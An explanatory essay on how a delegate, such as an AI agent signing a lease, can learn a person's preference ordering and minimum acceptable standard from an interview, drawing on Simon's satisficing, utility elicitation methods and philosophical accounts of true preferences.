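# Learning a Person's Values and Minimum Standard from a Preference Interview

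## What the interview is supposed to find out

A preference interview is a conversation in which one party learns what another wants in order to make decisions for them later. People have such conversations with letting agents, doctors and financial advisers, and lately with AI agents. Suppose a woman is moving to a new city for a job and has no time to look for a flat. She spends ten minutes telling an AI agent that she would like low rent and a short commute, and she gives it permission to sign. Offers will come in one at a time over some weeks, and no landlord will hold a flat while she decides, so the agent has to accept or reject each offer without asking her again.

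She is the principal, the person whose preferences count and for whom the delegate decides. The agent is the delegate, as a human letting agent with the same permission would be. Their ten minutes together are the opening interview.

The delegate needs two things from it. One is her preference ordering, a ranking of possible flats from best to worst by her own lights, with ties allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison: this person prefers X to Y. Such comparisons add up to a ranking if they are complete (for any two flats she prefers one or finds them equally good) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Utility is a number given to each flat so that the flats she prefers get higher numbers. The other thing the delegate needs is her bar, the lowest utility at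 which she would accept a flat rather than refuse it. With U(x) for the utility of flat x and b for the bar, the delegate's rule fits on one line:

accept x if and only if U(x) ≥ b

In this simplified example, only rent and commute matter to her. A rent of $2,000 a month has value 0 and a rent of $1,000 has value 1. A commute of 60 minutes has value 0 and one of 10 minutes has value 1. Values in between lie on a straight line, so $100 off the rent adds 0.1 to the rent value, and five minutes off the commute adds 0.1 to the commute value. Utility is the weighted sum of the two values, with weights that add up to 1. Finding her real weights takes separate questions, so for now the example uses 0.5 for both.

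| Flat | Rent | Commute | Rent value | Commute value | Utility at equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1,200 | 50 min | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B | $1,700 | 15 min | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | $1,400 | 40 min | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Adding the values up like this assumes that a shorter commute is worth as much to her in a cheap flat as in an expensive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of independence as a strong assumption, and it will be false for some people.

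### Better and good enough

At equal weights, B ranks first and A and C tie for second. The delegate can't decide from this ranking alone whether to accept flat A when it is the only one available. With a minimum standard of 0.55, the delegate refuses A and C and signs for B. At 0.45 it signs for whichever flat arrives first, and at 0.65 it refuses all three. Her ranking of the flats is the same in each case. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) describe a similar chooser, who considers the options in order and takes the first that clears a threshold. The threshold is higher on Mondays than on Fridays, so the choices differ by day although the underlying preferences do not.

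The delegate should sometimes take a flat that no weights would rank first. Flat C is never the best of the three, because it beats A only if rent has a weight below 0.5 and beats B only if rent has a weight above 0.625. But if C arrives first, the weights are equal and the bar is 0.5, the delegate should take it.

Philosophers draw a similar line between "better", which compares two things, and "good", which describes one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records attempts to define "good" in terms of "better". In the simplest, something is good if it is better than its negation. By this definition, a flat is good enough if taking it is better than not taking it. Formally, then, the bar is one more entry in the ordering, "refuse and keep looking". But its place, unlike those of the flats, depends on how many flats are on the market and when her present lease runs out. Neither changes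 how she ranks A against B, so a delegate that asks her only to compare flats will never learn where that entry belongs.

The idea that people choose by a bar goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon argued that "economic man" needs a complete ordering of all outcomes and more computing power than people have. A real chooser might get by with sorting outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are then both satisfactory, though anyone would rather have $25,000. One of Simon's replies to this objection was that the seller may never have both buyers in front of him, since he may have to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next. The delegate with the flats is in the same position, but needs the ordering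 if two acceptable flats are open on the same day. Simon had already written the condition much as it stands above in the paper's RAND Corporation draft (1953): the pay-off must be at least some constant k.

Simon named this procedure "satisficing" a year after the 1955 paper. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) explained that the chooser forms an aspiration about how good an option to look for, searches, and stops at the first option that meets it.

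People often state such a minimum as a list of limits. The lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017) describe a car buyer who wants an automatic with a five-star safety rating, go-faster stripes and a price below $10,000, and buys the first car on the lot that qualifies. Such a list can accept different options from a bar on utility. If the principal says "at most $1,500 and at most 45 minutes", only flat C passes, whereas a bar of 0.55 on the weighted sum lets through only B, because the sum allows a very short commute to make up for a high rent. Simon allowed for separate minimums, for instance when someone compares jobs by salary, climate and prestige and has no common unit for them. The rule U(x) ≥ b assumes a common unit. So a delegate that hears two limits should find out whether the principal would turn down a flat at $1,550 next door to the office.

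The bar is similar to a reservation price, which Wharton Global Youth's *Reservation Price* defines as the least a seller will accept or the most a buyer will pay. If flats differed only in rent, her bar would amount to a reservation price. When they also differ in commute, the most she would pay depends on the commute. With equal weights and a bar of 0.55, she would pay up to $1,800 for a 15-minute commute, $1,300 for 40 minutes and $1,100 for 50 minutes. That is why B passes at $1,700 even though A fails at $1,200.

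Simon noted two ways to define the line between accepting and refusing an offer. Psychologists would put it at the seller's aspiration level, and economists at the price where the seller is indifferent between selling and not selling. The two can differ, since a seller may hope for $15,000 and still prefer $14,000 to keeping the house. The delegate needs the economist's definition, because refusing a flat that the principal would have taken is a mistake even if the flat falls short of her hopes. In an appendix, Simon worked out that a fully informed seller should set the acceptance price at what he can expect to get by refusing today's offer and continuing to wait. To compute that price, he needs nearly complete knowledge of future offers. The principal has nothing close to that knowledge in her ten-minute interview, so any minimum she names is partly a guess about the market.

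### Measuring utility by asking

Economists long doubted that preferences could be measured in numbers. Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that, because pleasure could not be measured accurately, social scientists should only make comparisons of more and less. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern got around this problem by using choices that involve chance, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in the 1920s. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and is offered either a cup of coffee or a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If they take the coffee, the step from milk to coffee is bigger for them than the step from coffee to tea. Repeating the question with different odds gives answers that can be turned into a numerical scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern expected that simply asking people would be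 enough to get these answers.

Decision analysts, who advise organisations on difficult choices, conducted these interviews. *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions* (Keeney, 1972) reports an interview with the person who ordered whole blood for a hospital blood bank and had to trade off running short against letting blood expire. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) assesses the utilities of members of a consulting firm over ten attributes, covering their personal, professional and financial goals. Keeney's survey of such work, *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, covers applications ranging from the siting of airports and power plants to personal investment.

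Health economists also used preference questions of this type to value states of health, and some clinicians tried them on individual patients facing a decision. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* recommends modeling clinical methods partly on a good psychiatric interview, because a frightened and lonely patient may not have free access to their own values.

Online catalogues led to a much more limited kind of interview. A recommender system, software that proposes items a user might like, collects a few ratings from the user and predicts the rest. It can work without a minimum standard, because the user still decides which items to accept.

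An AI delegate accepts deals on a person's behalf. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* lists negotiating a lease among the tasks that people used to skip as not worth the effort but that agents could make feasible. In December 2025, for *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they would buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then traded real goods for them, with $100 each to spend. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and the agents closed deals without going back to anyone for approval, though Anthropic doesn't think people should deploy agents this way. One participant arrived at the exchange to find that his agent, which had a good idea of his tastes but a poor idea of which deals he would accept, had bought him the exact snowboard he already owned.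 Anthropic found the accuracy uncanny but doubted that a human would have made that purchase twice.

### Three places where error enters

Suppose the delegate comes out of the interview with equal weights and a bar of 0.55, and so signs for B.

The principal may not have known what she values, or may have known and not said it. If rent in truth carries a weight of 0.7 for her, then B is worth only 0.48, below her bar, and A, at 0.62, is the flat she would have wanted. Some preferences come only with experience. Simon remarks that nobody knows how well they like cheese until they have eaten some, and a daily hour and forty minutes of commuting is probably similar. (Whether there is always a settled value to be known is itself in dispute.)

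Longer interviews do not necessarily help. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su and Liu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each. The participants then answered 25 dilemma questions, and the researchers tried to predict their answers from the transcripts. For 85% of the wrong predictions, an auditor found no evidence in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The dilemmas were about values, not practical preferences such as rents and commutes, and the study's 85% figure doesn't show whether people lacked an answer or the interviewer never asked for it. Either way, reading those transcripts more carefully would have recovered little.

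The delegate can also misread a good answer. People mostly talk about their worries, and the delegate has to infer a utility and a bar from them. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) reproduces this difficulty in its experiments by having language models play decision-makers who have a private utility function and are told to speak as a human would. One of them, playing the head of a school, worries about after-school programmes because she needs changes to the timetable to stay within 20 minutes. The flat hunter might say that she wants "something decent". If she means 0.55 and the delegate takes her to mean 0.5, it will sign for A or C as soon as either comes up.

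A language model can introduce errors of its own when it turns the principal's words into numbers. If a model judges that the principal would pay $1,500 for one flat and $1,300 for another, it should also judge that $200 would make her indifferent to swapping them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested models for this kind of consistency and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise their judgments. When a model's numbers are inconsistent, some of them must be wrong, however clearly the principal spoke, but the inconsistency doesn't show which ones.

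Finally, an answer can be true when she gives it and false by the time the delegate acts on it. For example, her employer may start letting her work from home three days a week, which would make the commute matter less. Her bar is probably less stable than her weights. Simon noted that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. After three weeks without a flat, she might well settle for 0.5, while the delegate still holds to 0.55 and turns down C. Delegation makes this worse in one respect, because the principal doesn't see the offers. Simon's house seller starts high and adjusts his price as offers come in, but when a principal hands over the search, the delegate gets the experience that would have shifted her bar. A more careful opening interview would not prevent this, though a second conversation might.

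## What counts as a person's actual values

Suppose the flat hunter ends her interview by saying that quiet matters most to her in a home. She also mentions that in each of her last three moves, she chose a lively street over a back street with about the same rent and commute. A few days later she has two offers open, again alike in rent and commute. Flat D is in a silent cul-de-sac, and flat E is above a row of cafés. Whichever flat the delegate signs for, someone could object that the delegate got her values wrong.

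Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for judging whether a person's answers capture her actual values. The delegate could aim for what she would choose now, what she would choose if she were well informed and clear-headed, what she endorses when she reflects on her own wants, or what is good for her regardless of what she wants.

### What she wants and what is good for her

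If her choices are the target, the delegate signs for E. That target is easy to check, since anyone can show her both flats and see which she takes. But choices and preferences can differ. Rubinstein and Salant define mental preferences without requiring any choice. For example, a person can prefer one season to another without ever being able to choose between them. Her three choices may also have had causes other than liking. Perhaps the letting agents only held viewings on Saturday afternoons, when a café terrace looks its best and nobody is shouting under the window.

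The philosopher Daniel Hausman proposed a definition that allows for this. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), he defines a preference as a "total subjective comparative evaluation", meaning that someone prefers x to y if she ranks x higher after considering everything that, in her own view, affects how much she values the two. On this definition, the flat hunter's remark and her history may not conflict. "Quiet matters most" is about one feature of a flat, whereas her ranking depends on all of them. Friends nearby, a late bakery and a well-lit walk home could together outweigh quiet even if none of them matters as much on its own.

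One objection is that few people have considered everything relevant, so for many pairs of flats there may be no such evaluation yet. Hausman accepts that sound reasoning need not rank every pair, and says a complete ranking is needed only if preferences are to settle every choice. Hausman also denies that satisfying people's preferences is what makes their lives go well. Preferences are usually good evidence of well-being, but people hold false beliefs and sometimes knowingly act against their own interest. If the flat hunter prefers lively streets because her lonely brother visits more often there, flat E may be worse for her even though she wants the delegate to take it.

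The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton and the economist John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences a person would have if she were better informed. Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Harsanyi defined "true" preferences as those a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing. Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for her actual self, with all her limitations. This may differ from what the informed version would want for herself. For example, she might be bored of evenings in a cul-de-sac because she can vividly imagine a thousand of them, but still recommend them to a tired newcomer. Rosati (1995) calls such views "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

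To apply such an account, the delegate might give the flat hunter noise readings from two in the morning, and remind her how she slept and spent her evenings in her last flat. If she then wants D, the delegate should take D. Full information would be much harder to provide. David Sobel objected, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limitations these accounts idealise away help shape people's capacity to value things as they do. For example, part of the charm of a lively street may be not knowing who will turn up. Rosati argued that the wishes of a hypothetical self would lack authority over the actual person. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, begins with its premise that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Loeb (1995), who would abandon the approach, finds that Railton explains better than Brandt why informed desires should be an improvement, but only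 by idealising so much that a person's good may no longer be able to motivate her.

*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates actual, informed and ideal preferences, and defends the informed version against five objections while admitting serious practical difficulties. A delegate can avoid part of this dispute, because the objections count most against the claim that her good consists in what a fully informed version of her would want. The delegate needs only the weaker claim that she will choose better if she knows that the bar below flat E has a licence until 3 a.m. It can tell her this during the interview and ask for her preference again.

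She may also have views about her own wants. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to live above the cafés, from second-order desires, which concern the desires a person wants to have or to act on. For example, an addict may crave a drug but wish not to act on the craving. If the flat hunter says that she falls for a lively street every time and regrets it by spring, her second-order desire favours D. If she shrugs and says that quiet is what people her age are supposed to want, it favours E. Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent her any better than the first-order one. Frankfurt answered that a person can identify with a desire decisively, after which there is no point in asking about still higher-order desires. An interviewer would struggle to verify that in someone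 else. Second-order desires still matter especially when someone delegates a choice, because she may have handed over the search out of distrust of her own judgment at a viewing.

The flat hunter's choices, her informed choices and her reflective wishes may all have adapted to what she could get. Jon Elster illustrated such adaptive preferences with the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum wrote about women who had been deprived for so long that they no longer saw it as something to complain about. The flat hunter may have grown up beside a main road, found nothing quieter that she could afford in her twenties, and learned to like the noise. More information may not change that preference. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the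 new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

An objective account of well-being avoids this problem by listing what is good for people, such as sleep, whether or not they want it. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's health, but the child isn't mistaken about what tastes good. An adult who hires a letting agent hasn't asked the agent to decide what is good for her. Nussbaum answered the objection by listing capabilities, things people should be able to do, and leaving people free not to do them. A person with plenty of food, for example, may still choose to fast. Similarly, the delegate could make sure the principal knows she can have a quiet flat at the same rent, then let her choose a noisy one if she prefers it.

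Hausman's total evaluation is probably the most workable target for a delegate allowed to sign leases, as long as the delegate gives the person facts she lacks and asks whether she stands by her habits. Her concern for her brother then counts, and nobody overrules her to protect her sleep. But this target assumes that she already has a total evaluation or would reach one by thinking.

### Whether there is anything to find

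Many psychologists doubt that people usually have a settled order of preferences. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reported as a main theme of two decades of research that people often construct their preferences while answering, so the questions help shape them. Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same order. In experiments, though, people often rank options one way when choosing between them and another way when pricing them. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a 2006 book also titled *The Construction of Preference*, add that people may build a preference on the spot from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier compared the process to architecture rather than archaeology.

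On this view, the flat hunter may have no settled ranking of D and E behind either her words or her choices. When the interviewer asks what matters most in a home, she thinks of past annoyances and sincerely answers "quiet". When she views a flat and sees people at the café tables, she just as sincerely wants to be among them.

The interviewer then bears some responsibility for the answer. Kanwal and Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, generalise the point to AI systems, which they think help shape what people value. They recast alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values, as the problem of controlling how preferences change over time. That seems ambitious for a ten-minute interview about flats, but a person whom the delegate first asks "Do you sleep badly?" may well end up with different preferences than if it had first asked "Do you like going out?"

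The economist Charles Plott took the opposite position in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their early choices look erratic because they are still learning, and should become more consistent with experience. If Plott is right, the flat hunter's three moves are better evidence than her remark, since she knew from experience what living on a lively street was like when she made the second and third.

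*Preference discovery* (2025) tested how far such learning goes. The researchers gave online participants a utility function over fictitious goods, and the participants started with only guesses about how much each good was worth to them. They learned most of their preferences, but they tried fewer new goods as time went on, so some preferences stayed undiscovered. They reversed their choices mainly in early rounds. This supports Plott's account of how people learn preferences they already have. It can't show that people have such preferences in ordinary life, because the researchers assigned them in the experiment. It also suggests that after three lively streets, the flat hunter may never have found out what she thinks of a quiet one.

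Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky did much to undermine the standard theory of choice, took both sides of this question at different times. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts that he rejected Plott's hypothesis and later endorsed policies meant to help people follow their "true" preferences. Sugden and Kahneman debated by email whether the two positions were consistent.

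A compromise seems more plausible than either extreme, with some preferences lasting and others constructed when someone asks. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on constructed preference went too far, and that inherent preferences, or dispositions, are everywhere. Nobody constructs a preference for lower rent on the spot. The flat hunter may likewise have a lasting dislike of being woken and a lasting liking for company. But she is much more likely to make up the exchange rate between them, in dollars or minutes of commute, when the delegate asks for it, and unfortunately the utility function depends on that rate.

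### Correcting her answers

Some economists treat a person's inconsistent answers and decisions as mistakes, and hope to reconstruct the settled preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. Infante and colleagues, borrowing Hausman's term, call this preference purification. The best-known version comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Their benchmark is what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

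Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker developed a version that closely resembles a preference interview. A physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has the patient's answers to an earlier survey about risky health outcomes. The answers contradict one another. Had there been time, an interviewer could have pointed this out and asked the patient to reconsider. Instead, the physician fits a model that accounts for people's tendency to distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, then removes both biases and uses the rest of the model to choose a treatment.

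The flat hunter's delegate could do something similar with a model by Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, in which shoppers have constant weights for a product's features but overweight those that stand out from the average. If café terraces stand out at viewings, the delegate would reduce the influence it attributes to them, and its estimate might move from E towards D. This would be a correction only if she had constant weights to begin with.

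Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a reasoner with coherent preferences trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Their main argument uses Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria example, in which Joe takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, reasoning and self-control. He knows how the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better, he can follow his inclination towards whichever is in front without making a reasoning error. In that case, Joe's dependence on the display isn't a mistake either, and correcting his mistakes would not reveal a hidden ranking of cake and fruit.

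They exempt cases where one option is objectively better. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, we can safely assume that customers want to pay less, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. A delegate can freely correct such errors. If the flat hunter says she prefers a flat at $1,450 with $100 of compulsory monthly charges to an identical one at $1,500 with no extra charges, she has probably missed the charges. Her choice between quiet and company has no such objective ranking. Neither do the prices in an experiment where students who owned a mug valued it at more than twice as much as students who could choose between a mug and money. The prices are inconsistent, but nothing about the mug shows which is wrong.

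Hausman disputed the arguments that purified preferences lack a psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should instead aim at making people's choices easier. The three economists responded in *On the Econ within*. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, defends the idea behind purification differently, arguing that structural rationality can make sense of it without an inner agent who reasons perfectly. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, whereas procedural rationality concerns how she reasons. The analyst would then measure the flat hunter's answers against a standard of coherence.

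This answers the psychological complaint better than the practical one. Coherence may require her to settle on some exchange rate between quiet and company, but it doesn't favour any particular rate. Several coherent rankings may fit what she said equally well, some with D on top and some with E. She chooses among them herself if an interviewer points out the conflict and lets her resolve it, whereas a delegate that resolves it by formula makes the choice for her.

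### When neither flat is better

Even after careful thought, she may find that neither flat is better and that they aren't equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such options incommensurable and gave a test for them. Suppose she can't rank D and E, and the landlord of D then offers to install double glazing. She prefers D with double glazing to D without it. If D and E had been exactly equal, this small improvement would make her prefer D to E. If she still can't rank them, they were not equal. Ruth Chang describes some of these pairs as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

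No single utility function can represent this. If U(D) and U(E) differ, the function ranks the flats, which she doesn't. If they are equal, any improvement to D makes it better than E, which she denies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such pairs preferential gaps and cite experiments in which people have them. Their own example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom.

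One remedy is to use a range of weights instead of a single weight, and to count one flat as better than another only if it scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose we ignore rent and commute, so that the weights on quiet and street life add up to 1, and she will say only that the weight on quiet should be between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Flat | Quiet value | Street life value | Utility if quiet has weight 0.4 | Utility if quiet has weight 0.6 |
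| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| D with double glazing | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Double glazing improves D at both ends of the range, but E is still better than the improved D at one end and worse at the other, which is the pattern in Raz's test. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several formal tools of this kind, including utilities that are intervals and rewards that are lists of numbers.

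How much a gap in her preferences matters depends on the bar. With a bar of 0.45, D and E both pass at every weight in the range, so if they arrive in different weeks, the delegate can sign for the first without comparing them. With a bar of 0.55, each flat passes at some weights and fails at others, so the gap also leaves the accept-or-refuse rule incomplete.

Some defenders of utility functions still say the delegate might as well adopt a complete ranking, since it must do something and whatever it does could have come from one. That is reasonable advice for a single decision, but it would be a mistake to record the adopted ranking as hers, because next month's flat may differ from D and E in ways that make the arbitrary weight matter much more. She may also have a preference that she hasn't found yet. In a short interview this looks the same as a real gap, although a trial weekend in a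 quiet street could settle the matter if she does have a preference to find.

### Separating her values from her mistakes

A delegate could try to avoid these difficulties by collecting more behaviour and asking fewer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never be enough. In the flat hunter's case, the problem fits into two lines:

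| What she wants | How she chooses | What she does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Street life | Always takes the flat that suits her better | Takes the lively street |
| Quiet | Always takes the flat that suits her worse | Takes the lively street |

A fourth move would fit both lines equally well, and so would any number of further moves. In the general version, a person has a reward function R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all her biases. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows π perfectly. Even then, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that behaviour, because one possible planner outputs π no matter what reward function it receives.

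Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many fit, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. Reversing the signs of both takes hardly any extra code, so "wants quiet, chooses backwards" is about as simple as "wants street life, chooses well". Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person values nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she values each of her actions for its own sake and is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that any account people would find reasonable is more complex than these, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision.

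An observer therefore has to assume something about how people go wrong. The most common assumption in machine learning is noisy rationality, under which someone picks an option with probability proportional to exp(βU), where β measures how reliably she follows her utility. If the utilities of D and E differ by 0.1 and β is 10, she picks the better one about 73% of the time. The probability that she picks three lively streets in a row is about 0.39 if she prefers lively streets and 0.02 if she prefers quiet ones, so her history favours a preference for lively streets by about 20 to 1. But the formula depends only on the product of β and U, so changing the sign of both leaves every probability the same, as in the two-line example. The 20 to 1 ratio depends on assuming that β is positive and that her errors are independent. If Saturday viewings misled her in the same way each time, three moves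 provide little more evidence than one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a richer assumption called resource rationality, which holds that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so their errors tend to be ones that save effort. Always choosing the worse flat would save no effort, so the second line of the table becomes implausible. Decisions made after long thought also count for more than snap ones. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also thought that a version treating biases as optimal for ancestral environments would wrongly equate human goals with evolution's.

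Evidence about how someone decides can also help identify their values. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob, holds a strong hand and calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because his confident manner suggests he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An interview can reveal some of a person's reasoning, because the delegate can ask the flat hunter what she was thinking about when she took her last flat.

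This doesn't strictly escape the theorem, because talking is behaviour too, and "quiet matters most" is consistent with a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she values. A delegate that listens to her assumes that people mostly mean what they say about their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises like this normative assumptions, and think that humans must share some of them, since people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational. They also warn against treating people's judgements of their own rationality as final, because these shift with details such as the order of the questions. Trusting her words unless there is a specific reason to doubt them is still a much safer premise than any the delegate could infer from her moves alone.

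### Learning her reasons

Suppose the delegate does learn that she prefers D to E. Next week flat F comes up, on the lively street but with a bedroom at the back and thick walls. Her ranking of D and E gives little guidance on F. But if the delegate knows she wants quiet so she can sleep, and cafés so she won't be lonely in a new city, it can see that F is probably better than either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as basic, because people derive them from values and reasons. They call preference a thin concept because it only ranks one thing above another, whereas values such as beauty or health are thick concepts that both describe a thing and recommend it. In practice, someone who learns only a person's preferences will often extend them to new options in ways the person would reject. They propose modelling a decision in three steps. Someone choosing a flat,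 for example, evaluates each one separately for quiet and for company, then tries to put the two evaluations on one scale, and then decides. She may be clear about the separate evaluations but unable to combine them.

Their complaint applies to much of the field. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

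Defenders of preferences can reply that, on Hausman's definition, a preference already takes in every reason the person thinks relevant, so her preferences summarise her values. Decision analysts can add that their utilities are built from separate attributes, as in the rent and commute example, and that these attributes represent her reasons. "Hours of unbroken sleep" could be an attribute, and F would score high on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that there is much to be said for this, but object that it still assumes a common scale for all values, and that many evaluative concepts are too complex to treat as features. Whether a street would feel like home, for example, is harder to score than hours of sleep.

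The two sides are closer on narrow decisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single utility can work where people are willing to trade their values off, such as when buying groceries or planning travel. Renting a flat is probably a mixed case, because she can trade rent against commute easily enough, but the choice between D and E is partly about what sort of life she wants in the new city.

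*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preference matching but argues that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues misidentify the problem. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often drive social dysfunction, so an AI system needs a non-negotiable floor of objective standards. Such a floor matters when a principal wants the delegate to lie to landlords, but it doesn't help the delegate choose between two lawful flats.

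Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend aligning a general-purpose AI assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. When a person faces a hard choice, such an assistant would help them make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. The flat hunter's delegate can't stay neutral, because the landlords won't wait and she has told it to sign. It can only ask her during the interview what she wants it to do when quiet and company conflict.

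## Measuring how much a person prefers one thing to another

The flat hunter can trade rent against commute more easily than quiet against company, so the delegate can reasonably ask her for numbers about the first two. It needs more than rankings because, to add a rent value to a commute value, equal gaps on the two scales have to stand for equal gaps in how much she cares. Economists call such a scale cardinal. Like a temperature scale, it has an arbitrary zero and unit, and only differences on it are meaningful. A flat with a utility of 0.60 is therefore not twice as good as one at 0.30. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) warns against this misreading.

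### Rating

The quickest question is "Give the flat you like most 100 points and the flat you like least 0. How many points do the others get?" If r(x) is her rating of flat x, then

u(x) = r(x) / 100

The Government Analysis Function advises asking for a ranking first, because people repeat their rankings much more reliably than their ratings.

The formula assumes that her points reflect the strength of her preferences. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, see no reason to expect this for decisions that involve chance. She might give flat C 50 points and still prefer it to a coin toss between her best and worst flats. Its utility for such decisions would then be above 0.5, so her points would rank the flats correctly but misstate the differences in utility between them.

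A rating of a whole flat also combines the flat's features with how much she cares about them, so it is little help in evaluating a different flat. Rating makes most sense when the options are few and already known, or for an attribute without a natural unit, such as whether a street feels like home. For rent, the interviewer can ask for a midpoint: "At what rent would a drop from $2,000 to that rent be as good for you as a drop from that rent to $1,000?" That rent has value 0.5, and two more midpoint questions give the rents with values 0.25 and 0.75. If she says $1,500, the straight line in the running example is correct at that point.

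### Gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which the tea and coffee example illustrated, uses gambles. A certainty-equivalent question for the flat hunter would be: "A landlord will set your rent by tossing a coin, $1,000 for heads and $2,000 for tails. What fixed rent would be just as good as the toss?" For a gamble that gives x with probability p and otherwise z, her answer CE satisfies

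u(CE) = p·u(x) + (1 − p)·u(z)

With u($1,000) = 1 and u($2,000) = 0, the rent she considers as good as a coin toss between the two has a utility of 0.5. Someone who cared only about the average rent would name $1,500. If she names $1,600, she would pay $100 more than the average to avoid the toss, and a straight line between the two endpoints, which gives $1,600 a utility of 0.4, is too low. Her answer for a toss between $1,000 and $1,600 then gives the rent with utility 0.75, and her answer for a toss between $1,600 and $2,000 gives the rent with utility 0.25.

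The probability-equivalent question, also known as the standard gamble, fixes the outcomes and varies the odds: "You can have the flat at $1,600, or a ticket that gets you the same flat at $1,000 with probability p and at $2,000 otherwise. At what p would you not mind which you got?" Since the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0,

u($1,600) = p

Doctors use the standard gamble because it works for things that have no unit. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives the usual clinical wording, in which a pill cures a patient's condition with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. Interviewers rarely ask the patient for p directly. They vary it until the patient switches between taking the pill and living with the condition, and the final figure depends partly on how they vary it.

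Both formats assume that people value a gamble at its expected utility and take the stated probabilities at face value, but many people don't. Suppose the flat hunter treats a 50% chance of the good rent as if it were 40%. Then her answer of $1,600 has a utility of 0.4, as the straight line predicted, and the interviewer has misread how she treats probabilities as how she values rent.

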